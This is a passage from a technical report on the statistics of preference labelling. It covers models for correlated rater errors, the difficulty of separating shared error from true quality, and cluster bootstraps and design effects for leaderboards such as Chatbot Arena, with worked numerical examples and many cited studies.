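A third version suits data in which the ratings of an item are interchangeable. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* gives each item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution. The number of acceptances *k*ᵢ out of *n* ratings then follows a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions:

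$$k_i \sim (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{BetaBin}\big(n,\ \varepsilon_0 s,\ (1-\varepsilon_0)s\big) + \pi\,\mathrm{BetaBin}\big(n,\ (1-\varepsilon_1)s,\ \varepsilon_1 s\big), \qquad s=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

Here π is the share of good items, ε₀ is the rate at which raters accept bad items, ε₁ is the rate at which they reject good ones, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item given the item's true class. The design effect for a vote uses this correlation. Estimating ρ requires more labels per item than most preference datasets have. If ρ is known, three ratings per item are enough to estimate π, ε₀ and ε₁. If ρ is unknown, four ratings can leave two solutions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* proves that five suffice in almost all cases, assuming that raters accept good items more often than bad ones.

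The study tested the model on the repeated AI judgments described earlier. The version with independent errors underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for ε₀ never contained the value calculated from human labels. On the half of the benchmark where good and bad answers were equally common, the beta-binomial version's intervals contained the right value 90% of the time. The model may fit human votes less well because people differ in their error rates.

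The estimates in all three versions depend on an assumed shape for the variation between items, and the labels may not be enough to determine which shape is right. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that assuming the wrong form of dependence biases the estimated error rates, and that with few tests, comparing model fit may not identify the right form.

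A small example shows how this can happen. Three interchangeable raters label a large set of items, each response is better half the time, and all three raters agree on 64% of items. Given that symmetry, the 64% is the only information in the labels. At least three explanations fit it exactly:

| Explanation | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| On every item, each rater is independently right 86% of the time | 14% |
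| Half the items are so easy that nobody errs, and on the rest each rater is right 60% of the time | 20% |
| Each rater is right 86% of the time on nine items in ten, and wrong 86% of the time on the tenth, where the worse response is misleading | 21% |

Two more raters would help separate the first two explanations, because five raters would be unanimous on 47% of items under the first and 54% under the second. But the first and third would still match with any number of raters, because an item on which 86% of people choose the wrong response produces the same votes as one on which 86% choose the right one.

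For the two epidemiological models, Koukounari and colleagues report that, in earlier simulations, ten or fewer tests were typically too few to tell the forms of dependence apart, even though the resulting error rates differed substantially. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each item had three to five raters. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring dependence can bias the estimates, and recommends choosing its form in advance from knowledge of how the tests work. For preference labels, that would mean deciding which raters share a training session or a cue such as length.

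### Finding raters who err alike

Other repairs concern the raters instead of the items. Chu and colleagues give each rater an individual confusion matrix and add one that all raters share. A label comes from the shared matrix with probability ω and from the individual one otherwise:

$$P(y_{ir}=l \mid z_i=k) = \omega_{ir}\,\theta^{\text{shared}}_{kl} + (1-\omega_{ir})\,\theta^{(r)}_{kl}$$

A neural network predicts ω from features of the item and the rater, while a second network learns to classify the items themselves.

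They tested this on human labels. In LabelMe, crowdworkers sorted photographs into eight kinds of scene, and 61.0% of the workers had at some point labelled a street as "inside city". In a music dataset, 63.6% of annotators had labelled metal as rock. A classifier trained with the shared matrix reached 87.1% accuracy on LabelMe and 84.1% on the music dataset, compared with 79.8% and 72.5% for classifiers trained on majority votes. On photographs of open country, which 44.1% of annotators had mistaken for forest, the shared-matrix classifier was 67.2% accurate, compared with 54.2% for the best rival method.

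The evidence for the shared matrix is weaker than these gains suggest. The researchers could not distinguish the two kinds of matrix from the labels alone, so they added a penalty that forces them to differ. Without the penalty, accuracy on LabelMe was 85.7%, close to the 85.3% of the best competing method. A shared matrix also describes which mistakes raters make, but not whether they make them on the same items. Two raters who each mistake 30% of streets for "inside city" may do so on different photographs, and their errors coincide on particular items only to the extent that ω varies between items. When raters compare two responses shown in random order, a shared matrix can represent a common habit of choosing the first one but not a common preference for longer responses.

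Ising models, which physicists developed for magnets, describe dependence between particular pairs of raters. In Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, the probability of a set of votes *y*₁ to *y*_K, coded 0 or 1, is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_K \mid z) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_r h^{(z)}_r y_r + \sum_{r<s} W^{(z)}_{rs}\, y_r y_s\Big)$$

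Each *h* sets how readily a rater votes 1, and each *W* sets how strongly two raters tend to vote 1 together. If the *W*s are the same whichever answer is right, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for raters who duplicate each other. If the *W*s differ, the amount of agreement is also evidence about the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct cases in which every rater is better than chance, yet a method that assumes independence misclassifies a fixed share of items however many raters vote. In these cases the raters sometimes converge on the wrong answer, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

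When the order of the responses is random and raters have no position bias, the *W*s should be the same for both answers, because swapping the responses reverses every vote. A weighted vote would then be enough. The weights are hard to estimate, though, because ten raters form 45 pairs, each with its own *W*, and in most human datasets many pairs of raters have no items in common. In the study's tests, which used ten AI judges on relevance, toxicity and summarisation tasks, the method outperformed the classical ones.

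Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look instead for a few hidden factors behind all the scores, one for quality and others for influences such as length or style. Their method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, Θ, and splits it into two parts:

$$\Theta = S - L$$

*S* represents direct links between particular judges and has few non-zero entries off its diagonal. *L* represents the effects of the hidden factors and has low rank, so a few patterns account for all of it. In the version for continuous scores, Zhao and colleagues treat the strongest pattern in *L* as quality and weight each judge by how closely that judge follows it.

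This assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. The underlying theorem also requires the factors to affect the judges in clearly different patterns. An influence that affects only some judges, or pushes them in opposite directions, can meet that condition. In the running example, the true value and the shared error both enter every rating in full, so they form one pattern in *L* and the method would attribute all of it to quality.

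CARE has been useful for combining AI judges, at least where its assumption suits the data. On six scoring datasets, it had the lowest error of the methods compared. The largest improvement Zhao and colleagues report is 26.8% over majority voting, but the improvement over simple averaging on the same data is 9%. On six classification and preference datasets, one of its two versions came first on five, but the choice of version mattered. On SHP, a preference dataset, the version that takes the strongest pattern as quality was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for simple averaging and 69.5% for the other version. These tests combined only AI judges' ratings and used human labels to score the results.

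### Adjusting for severe raters

Exam boards have long had to deal with markers who are harsher than others, and psychologists have developed models for this purpose. The many-facet Rasch model applies to ratings on a scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } m)}{P(\text{score } m-1)} = \theta_i - \delta_q - \alpha_r - \tau_{rm}$$

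where θᵢ is the quality of the output, δ*_q* is how demanding the criterion is (coherence, for instance), αᵣ is the rater's severity, and τ*ᵣₘ* describes how readily that rater moves from one score to the next. The data must connect the raters, directly or through others, by having them judge some of the same material. Otherwise a low score could mean a harsh rater or a bad output.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to human ratings from an OpenAI study, in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries on four seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. After adjustment, two AI models trained on human feedback ranked above every other source, partly because severe raters had scored one of them. But the statistical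 model had to be fitted separately for each source, because a version with source as a term could not be estimated. Separate fits may not share a zero point, and no outside measure of quality was available to show which ranking was better. The researchers describe the analysis as a proof of concept.

Rasch models also help diagnose problems with a rating scale. In *VetScore* (2026), veterinary students and practitioners rated how harmful false claims could be, and the Rasch results suggested that they disagreed because they used the scale differently, not because they were inconsistent. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a hate speech dataset labelled by 11,143 people. The dataset's creators had to reduce a five-point question about genocide to two options because the human raters' use of the scale did not follow a sensible order. When nine AI models answered a similar question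 about violence, their use of the scale was disordered too, but this was hidden by good agreement between them (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76).

In the report's rating model, severity is part of the rater's own tendency, *b*ᵣ, and adjusting for it makes scores from different raters comparable. The shared error *c*ᵢ is absorbed into the output's estimated quality, θᵢ. If a fabricated citation impresses every rater, the model overestimates the output's quality. Severity is also measured relative to a reference, usually the average rater, so the model cannot be used to detect that all the raters are too lenient.

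The hierarchical rater model tackles a different weakness of the Rasch model, which counts each extra rating as fresh evidence about the person or system under test. The hierarchical model puts an ideal rating, ξ, between the two. A test-taker's ability determines the probability of each ideal rating for an answer, and each rater reports that ideal rating with error:

$$P(y_r = m \mid \xi) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{(m-\xi-\varphi_r)^2}{2\psi_r^2}\right)$$

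Here φᵣ is the rater's bias and ψᵣ is the rater's inconsistency. A hundred raters can then establish the ideal rating of one answer, but they cannot substitute for a sample of a hundred answers, just as 1,000 people judging one prompt could not rank two AI models. The ideal rating is inferred from the raters' consensus, however, so it includes any error they all share.

### Why the labels reveal only a sum

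Take two raters *r* and *s* who judge the same items. Each rating is *μ* + *t*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ + *b*ᵣ + *e*ᵢᵣ, and the parts are uncorrelated. Across items, *μ* and each rater's *b* are constant, and the two raters' individual noise is unrelated, so the covariance between their ratings is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_{ir},\,y_{is}) = \mathrm{Var}(t_i)+\mathrm{Var}(c_i) = 0.30+0.15 = 0.45$$

All other pairs of raters have the same covariance. With more raters and items, we can estimate the 0.45 more precisely, but we still cannot separate it into 0.30 and 0.15.

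No calculation that uses only the ratings can separate the true value *t*ᵢ from the shared error *c*ᵢ, because every rating depends on them only through their sum. If we call *t*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ the true value and set the shared error to zero, every rating stays the same, so the data are equally probable under both descriptions. A Bayesian analysis will produce separate estimates, but its prior assumptions determine how the sum is split.

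The split makes a large difference to the effective number of raters:

| True value | Shared error | Covariance between raters | Effective number of ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 10.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.0 |

From the ratings alone, an analyst could say only that the ten raters are worth between 2 and 10 independent ones.

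If only some raters share an error, the covariances differ between pairs, which gives an analyst more information. Suppose raters A and B ignore length, while C and D both favour long answers. The covariance would be 0.30 between A and B, 0.30 between A and C, and 0.45 between C and D. An analyst could see that C and D have something extra in common but not whether it is an error, because the same numbers would arise if C and D were the only raters who checked citations and A and B missed part of the truth.

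### Splitting the sum with a reference or a second pool

New measurements can separate the true value from the shared error, which the ratings alone cannot do. The most direct is a reference score that contains the true value but not the shared error. Suppose an expert checks each item against sources and gives a score *t*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ, where the expert's error *u*ᵢ is unrelated to the raters' errors. The covariance between a rater and the expert is then Var(*t*ᵢ), or 0.30. Subtracting this from the covariance between two raters, 0.45, leaves 0.15 for the variance of the shared error.

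The expert can be imprecise, since independent noise does not change the covariance on average. But the expert's scores must be on the same scale as the raters' scores. An expert who doubled every difference between items would also double the covariance with the raters, to 0.60. If the expert's noise has a variance of 0.10 and errors are roughly normal, ten raters and 200 items would give a 95% interval for the shared error of about 0.09 to 0.21. Ten raters would be worth between 2.9 and 4.4 independent ones, a much narrower range than 2 to 10.

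Reference answers on some of the items can be enough. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd later found that having reference answers for even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. With some reference answers, the beta-binomial model needs only two ratings per item and can handle raters who are wrong more often than right. The proof requires that, among items with the same known characteristics, the choice of which to check does not depend on the ratings, which rules out checking only the items on which raters disagreed.

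A second rater pool can reveal part of the shared error without any reference. Suppose that 0.08 of the 0.15 is common to both pools, for example because everyone trusts a confident tone, and that 0.07 is specific to each pool, for example because of its training. If the pool-specific errors are unrelated, the covariances are:

| Who rates the same items | Covariance | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
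| Two raters from the same pool | 0.45 | True value, common error, pool-specific error |
| Two raters from different pools | 0.38 | True value, common error |
| A rater and an independent reference | 0.30 | True value |

The first two rows differ by 0.07, which is the pool-specific part of the shared error. The remaining 0.08 can't be separated from the rest of the 0.38, for the same reason that the 0.15 couldn't be separated from the rest of the 0.45. Someone who took 0.07 for the whole shared error would conclude that ten raters from one pool are worth 5.0 independent raters instead of 3.4. A pool comparison can therefore show that raters are less independent than they seem, but a difference of zero would not show that they are independent.

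The estimate also assumes that any pattern that only one pool's raters share is error. If one pool consists of doctors who notice a wrong dose that other people miss, they agree partly because they are right.

### When the references may share the error

If the expert makes some of the raters' mistakes, the expert's error is correlated with the raters' shared error. With a covariance of 0.05 between the two, the analyst estimates a variance of 0.35 for the true value and only 0.10 for the shared error, and ten raters appear to count as 4.2 independent ones. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives a way to estimate such contamination using two references, even if both are contaminated.

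The method uses four covariances. *K* is the covariance between two raters, *M*₁ and *M*₂ are those between the raters and each reference, and *P* is the one between the two references. If β₁ and β₂ are the references' covariances with the shared error, then

$$K=\sigma_t^2+\sigma_c^2,\qquad M_1=\sigma_t^2+\beta_1,\qquad M_2=\sigma_t^2+\beta_2,\qquad P=\sigma_t^2+\frac{\beta_1\beta_2}{\sigma_c^2}$$

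where σ*ₜ*² is the variance of the true value and σ*_c*² that of the shared error. Subtracting σ*ₜ*² from each covariance makes (*K* − σ*ₜ*²)(*P* − σ*ₜ*²) equal to (*M*₁ − σ*ₜ*²)(*M*₂ − σ*ₜ*²), since both products are β₁β₂. Solving for the true-value variance gives

$$\sigma_t^2=\frac{KP-M_1M_2}{K+P-M_1-M_2}$$

In the running example, suppose β₁ is 0.03 and β₂ is 0.06. The four covariances are then 0.45, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.312, and the formula gives 0.0216/0.072, or 0.30. Assuming that the first reference had none of the shared error would have given 0.33. The formula is undefined when either reference contains as much of the shared error as the raters do, because the denominator is then zero.

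This does not contradict the earlier proof, because the extra information comes from an assumption. Sunkavalli assumes that a single shared error affects all raters equally and that nothing else links the errors of raters or references, and describes this assumption as untestable. If a second error affected both raters and references, the formula would count it as true value. A second error shared by all the raters but by neither reference would also distort the result. Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator when every judge used the same template. By that standard, raters who all follow one set of instructions may be unsuitable too.

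Some violations of the assumptions can be detected from the labels. If all raters share the error equally, every pair should have about the same covariance, and Sunkavalli tests for this before applying the formula. The estimator works in simulations, but both real panels tested so far failed. One consisted of three people who had rated 431 stories for coherence; the spread of their covariances was 0.589, above the rejection threshold of 0.247. The other consisted of six AI judges. Sunkavalli applied the formula to the AI judges despite the failed test, using artificial references whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the shared error. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, respectively.

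Preference labels are a further obstacle because they record only a choice or a rough strength of preference. Sunkavalli shows that if both the raters and the references use such coarse scales, no number of references can identify the contamination; correlations of 0.3 and 0.8 can fit the same data. Identification becomes possible in principle with at least three finely scored references. In simulations with 431 items and noise modelled on the three story raters, the method's average estimate was 0.71 when the true correlation was 0.7, but it estimated 0.37 for a completely clean reference.

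## Resampling studies that keep each rater's labels together

A preference study repeated with new raters and new prompts would produce a somewhat different win rate or ranking. The bootstrap estimates how different, using only the data already collected. If a dataset records who gave each label, the bootstrap can also show how much the effective sample size falls because raters gave more than one label. It cannot detect an error that every rater shares, because every resample contains that error too.

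### Drawing labels one at a time

To bootstrap a win rate from 1,000 labels, an analyst draws 1,000 of them at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some labels appear several times in the new dataset, and about 37% do not appear at all. The analyst calculates the win rate in the new dataset, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

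A bootstrap that resamples individual labels treats each one as independent evidence. In an earlier example, ten people each judged 100 different prompts. Every resample of those labels contains roughly 100 from each person, so the bootstrap doesn't measure how the result might change with ten different people. The design effect in that example was 5.95, so the true standard error is 2.4 times the bootstrap estimate, and an interval labelled 95% would contain the right value only about 58% of the time.

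Researchers still often resample single votes. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models, did so with 2,696 votes from only seven people, an average of 385 each. If votes from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, as in the running example, the design effect for an average would be at least 20 and the intervals should be about 4.5 times as wide. Resampling single votes may be the only option for public voting sites. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that its data do not identify voters and that one person may have voted several times.

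### Drawing raters, items or both

The remedy is to draw people instead of labels:

1. Draw raters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original dataset.
2. Include all the labels from each rater drawn, and include them twice if the rater comes up twice.
3. Recalculate the win rate, or fit the ranking model again.
4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the results.

Resampling items works the same way, keeping all the labels on an item together. If no prompt appears more than once, resampling raters is enough, because each prompt has only one rater and is always resampled with that rater.

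If raters overlap on items, the analyst draws raters and items separately and multiplies the counts. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), a participant is drawn twice and an item three times, so every row with that pair enters the resample six times. Owen calls this method the pigeonhole bootstrap.

According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), McCullagh proved that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed data, and the pigeonhole bootstrap, which draws rows and columns separately, usually overstates the variance mildly. The excess is about twice the variance from drawing single labels, which adds about two to the design effect. When ten people all judge the same 100 prompts, a design effect of 10 would appear as 12, and the standard error would be about 10% too large. If no rater or item repeats, a design effect of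 1 would appear as 3, so the method is a poor choice for data with little dependence.

*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that, with enough data, the pigeonhole bootstrap works for a broad class of fitted models as well as for averages. Hounyo and Lin (2026), in *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*, developed a bootstrap for linear regression because estimates from two-way clustered data are not always normally distributed, even in large samples.

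### A design effect for each coefficient

For a Bradley-Terry model, a cluster-robust variance formula can replace the resampling. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of AI judges, uses one that groups judgments by item, because an ambiguous item can mislead many judges at once. The same formula works when judgments are grouped by rater.

For each label *l*, let **x**ₗ be a list with one entry per model: 1 for the model that wrote the first response, −1 for the model that wrote the second, and 0 for the rest. Let *y*ₗ be 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and let *p*ₗ be the probability of that choice under the fitted model. Then

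$$I=\sum_l p_l(1-p_l)\,\mathbf{x}_l\mathbf{x}_l^{\top},\qquad \mathbf{s}_r=\sum_{l\ \text{by rater}\ r}(y_l-p_l)\,\mathbf{x}_l,\qquad V=I^{+}\Big(\sum_r \mathbf{s}_r\mathbf{s}_r^{\top}\Big)I^{+}$$

*I*⁺ is a generalised inverse, needed because adding the same amount to every model's score changes nothing. It is also the ordinary variance, which assumes independent labels. The term **s**ᵣ adds up how far rater *r*'s choices departed from the predictions. For a rater with no particular leaning, the departures mostly cancel. For one who keeps choosing model A more often than predicted, they accumulate, and squaring the total makes *V* larger. Dividing the two variances gives a design effect for each coefficient *k*:

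$$\text{design effect}_k=\frac{V_{kk}}{(I^{+})_{kk}}$$

To compare two models, the analyst divides the two variances of the difference between their scores instead.

Suppose ten raters each compare models A and B on 100 prompts, and A's response is the longer one on half of each rater's prompts. The fitted model has one coefficient for A's advantage and another for length, coded 1 if A's response is longer and −1 if it is shorter. Five raters choose A 55 times and five choose it 45 times. Five choose the longer response 65 times and five choose it 35 times. Both coefficients come out at zero, with the same ordinary variance, but their cluster-robust variances differ:

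| Coefficient | Ordinary variance | Clustered by rater | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's advantage over B | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Length | 0.004 | 0.036 | 9 | 111 |

A single effective sample size for the whole dataset would be wrong for at least one of these coefficients.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French site where visitors compare two anonymous models. Each standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning. The 95% interval was 16.0% to 22.4% when they resampled votes and 15.2% to 23.6% when they resampled whole weeks, so resampling weeks gave a variance about 1.7 times as large. In a fuller model, this ratio was about 1.4 for variety of vocabulary and about 0.9, or essentially no inflation, for bold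 text.

Resampling whole weeks keeps together the votes a person cast in one week but separates them from votes the same person cast in other weeks. The Compar:IA release has no user identifier, so nobody can use it to directly measure the dependence among one user's votes.

The design effect is an estimate, and the bootstrap can provide an interval for it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) did this for 12,032 benchmark questions in 14 subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.0002, but the groups were so large that the design effect was 1.19, with a 90% interval of 1.00 to 1.64. The same procedure works with raters in place of subjects.

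All these methods need a reasonable number of raters. *Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) warns that procedures designed for many clusters may be unreliable with few. With ten raters, the formula above can capture at most nine separate patterns of variation, so on a leaderboard of 20 models, some combinations of scores would appear to have no uncertainty.

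### Safety ratings with and without rater identity

How much does rater identity matter in practice? Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested this on three datasets that identify their raters. In DICES, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In a Stanford dataset, 17,280 people judged the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments, in batches of 20. In D3code, 4,309 people from 21 countries judged the offensiveness of 4,554 items. The researchers compared three ways of drawing labels:

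| Scheme | What it draws | Where they used it |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Items and raters, with every drawn rater labelling every drawn item | DICES |
| S2 | Items, then new raters for each item, without tracking them across items | All three datasets |
| S3 | Whole batches, then items and raters within each batch | Toxicity |

From each dataset they simulated a reference set of labels and two AI models. For model A's answers, they kept the reference set's items and drew raters again by the same scheme. They did the same for model B, then changed a fraction of its answers at random, 30% in the main results. They wanted to find how many labels a test needs to detect that B is worse. One of their measures was accuracy, the share of items on which a model's most common label matched the reference set's.

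On DICES with 5,000 labels, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 under S1, which keeps track of raters, and 0.019 under S2, which ignores rater identity. If the simulated differences are roughly normal, their variance was about 1.4 times as large under S1. For the weaker contrast, where only 20% of B's answers were changed, S2 detected the difference at 25,000 labels, but S1 did not detect it at any budget tested, up to 50,000.

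On the toxicity data, the number of labels needed to detect the difference in accuracy rose from 500 under S2 to 2,500 under S3. With one rater per comment, 500 labels involve 500 separate draws of a rater under S2 but only 25 under S3, because each rater labels a batch of 20. Pandita and colleagues tested only certain budgets (250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and so on), so the real increase could be anywhere between twofold and tenfold. Part of the increase may also come from the comments, if those in the same batch resemble each other.

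D3code provides no evidence on this question because the researchers used only S2 on it. None of the three datasets contains pairwise preferences. A strict rater gives many items a worse safety rating, which makes that rater's labels correlated. When the same rater chooses between two responses in random order, strictness towards both largely cancels out. Preference labels could therefore be less correlated within raters than these ratings, unless raters consistently favour one model's style.

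### Seven readers with 20 votes each

In pairwise comparisons of short stories, readers had such leanings. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared stories by models trained to reason with stories by models without that training. The study had three match-ups of models, each with 20 pairs of stories. The students answered six questions about every pair, including which story provoked more emotion and which they preferred overall. This gives 18 cells, one for each question in each match-up, with 20 votes from each student in every cell.

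If the 140 votes in a cell were independent, a standard interval for a percentage (the Wilson interval) would exclude an even split in 11 of the 18 cells. The study instead fitted a model that allows for both kinds of repetition:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{reader } a \text{ prefers the reasoning model's story in pair } i)}{P(\text{reader } a \text{ prefers the other story})}=\beta_0+u_i+v_a$$

Here *u*ᵢ varies between story pairs and *v*ₐ between readers. With both included, only five cells excluded an even split. Four of the cells show how much the intervals changed:

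| Match-up and question | Votes for the reasoning model | Interval for independent votes | Interval with pairs and readers modelled | Approximate design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 against V3, emotion | 61.4% | 53–69% | 51–72% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 (auto) against GPT-4o, overall preference | 60.0% | 52–68% | 43–78% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 (high) against GPT-4o, overall preference | 62.9% | 55–70% | 46–81% | 4.9 |
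| GPT-5 (high) against GPT-4o, authenticity | 52.1% | 44–60% | 28–75% | 8.2 |

"Auto" and "high" are settings for how long GPT-5 reasons. The last column is the square of the ratio between the two widths. In the third row (overall preference), 140 votes were equivalent to only about 28 independent ones. The apparent preference for GPT-5 over GPT-4o was no longer statistically significant at either setting.

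Most of the change came from the readers. Ten cells excluded an even split when the researchers resampled only story pairs, almost as many as with independent votes, but only five did when they resampled only readers. For overall preference, the correlation between votes on the same pair was 0.030, which gives a design effect of 1.18 with seven votes per pair. Resampling only pairs would be appropriate for predicting what these seven students would think of new stories, but generalising to other readers requires including the variation between readers.

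The study also removed one reader at a time and concluded that no individual drives the results, because the overall result never moved by more than 4.1 percentage points. But one reader preferred the reasoning models 80% of the time and another only 36.7%, against an average of 55.2%. These differences alone imply a standard error of at least 4.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for 420 independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 between votes by the same reader, close to the value invented for the running example.

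Seven readers are too few to estimate any of this precisely. Resampling seven readers understates the variance between them by about 14% on average and can produce only 1,716 different sets. The study did not adjust its intervals for its 18 comparisons, so one of the five remaining results could easily be due to chance.

### Why Chatbot Arena showed almost no inflation

Lee's finding of almost no variance inflation in Chatbot Arena does not necessarily contradict the story study, because the two analyses tested different kinds of dependence. Lee grouped votes by prompt, for model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. More than 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote, and only one group in the entire dataset contained two.

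When every group has one vote, the cluster-robust formula reduces to the ordinary variance, whatever the votes are. The ratio of the two variances would therefore have been 1.000 even if a single visitor had cast all 200 votes for a model pair, on 200 different prompts. Lee's second check, which kept only one vote per prompt, changed the win rates by at most 0.07 percentage points. It is no more informative than the first, because there were almost no extra votes to remove.

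Testing for dependence among one user's votes would require user identifiers, and testing whether different users make the same mistakes would require several users to judge the same prompt.

User dependence could still be small for a particular pair of models. If a site pairs its models at random, a frequent visitor's votes spread over many pairs, and each pair gets only a few. But a model's overall score combines all of its comparisons, and one visitor may have contributed many of them.

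### More items or more raters per item

Someone with a fixed budget of labels has to choose between judging more items and collecting more labels on each. Suppose a different person gives every label. With *N* items and *K* raters per item, the variance of the dataset average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_e}{NK}$$

The budget fixes *NK*, so the second term does not change. Only more items can reduce the first. For an individual item's target, however, only more raters help. In the running example, a budget of about 1,000 labels gives:

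| Raters per item | Items | Effective sample size for the dataset average | Error variance of each item's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 333 | 526 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 100 | 198 | 0.205 |

Experiments on real labels also show diminishing returns from repeated labels. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much extra votes on an item improve predictions of a panel's labels. On IEMOCAP, a dataset of emotion labels, the first additional vote reduced prediction error (measured as negative log-likelihood) by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. Two other datasets showed a similar drop. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading the votes across all items did better than concentrating them on fewer items. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that also favours labelling more items, given a large enough budget and certain assumptions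 about binary comparisons.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, reach a more mixed conclusion from simulations. They recommend more items for testing whether a model matches the majority vote, and more raters per item, often more than ten, for capturing the range of opinion. They report that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the balance between items and raters suits the measure.

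The simulations behind that figure treated labels on different items as independent, even when the same person might have given them. When Pandita and colleagues kept each rater's labels together on DICES, 1,000 labels were still enough to detect a difference between the models' distributions of opinion, but detecting a difference in accuracy required 5,000. The best number of raters per item for measuring the distributions rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. For accuracy, one rater per item was best on the toxicity data, as Korn and Welty's advice would suggest, but 40 were best on DICES.

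A design with 1,000 labels and 100 raters per item covers only ten conversations. It can succeed in these simulations because both models answer the same items and model B's random changes affect every item at the same rate. Real models differ more on some prompts than on others, and ten conversations would be too few to measure that variation well. The simulations therefore probably favour repeated labels more than a comparison of real models would.

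Another option is to find the prompts on which two models differ most and collect the remaining labels there. Lee tested this by replaying existing votes. The average chance of detecting a difference rose from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench, a set of fixed questions with several human judgments each, but did not rise on Chatbot Arena. This approach can show that two models differ on some prompts, but the win rate on the selected prompts does not estimate the win rate across everything users ask.

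The total number of raters also matters. Splitting 1,000 prompts equally among 100 raters instead of ten raises the effective sample size for the dataset average from 168 to 690, even though each prompt still has only one rater.

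## Comparing separate rater pools on the same items

Resampling shows how much a result depends on which members of a pool took part, but researchers need a second pool's labels on the same items to see how the result would change with people recruited or trained differently.

A second pool can reveal an error that is specific to the first. If a training session taught raters to reward long answers, raters who never attended it will choose differently on the affected items. The difference between within-pool and between-pool covariance estimates the size of the error. This comparison cannot detect errors caused by something that misleads both pools, such as a convincing fabricated citation.

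### Experts and crowdworkers

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref had 227 annotators in two pools, crowdworkers and experts, and two people from each pool judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the verdicts of the expert and crowdworker pools. The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, leaving no majority, so Jha focused on the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these items, counting ties as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 items. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

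If the other MultiPref items are included, the reversal rate depends on how the analyst handles ties. It is 2.5% if every split within a pool counts as a tie, and 29.8% under the rule Jha used to rank the models. Yet in both datasets, the two pools ranked the six models in the same order.

Jha also had three AI judges label a sample of MultiPref. All three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. An outside judge should agree equally often with two interchangeable pools, so this is some evidence that the pools differ. The three comparisons are weaker evidence than three separate tests would be, because they all used the same annotators' labels.

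### Reversals that chance would produce

Two pools with identical opinions can still choose opposite winners when only two raters from each pool judge an item. Suppose 80% of experts and 80% of crowdworkers favour the same response on every item, and nobody records a tie. Two raters from one pool both favour that response 64% of the time and both reject it 4% of the time. Both pairs are therefore unanimous on 46% of items (0.68 × 0.68). They are unanimous for opposite responses on 5.1% of items (2 × 0.64 × 0.04), which is 11% of the items where both pairs are unanimous. If opinion splits 90–10 instead, that 11% falls to 2.4%.

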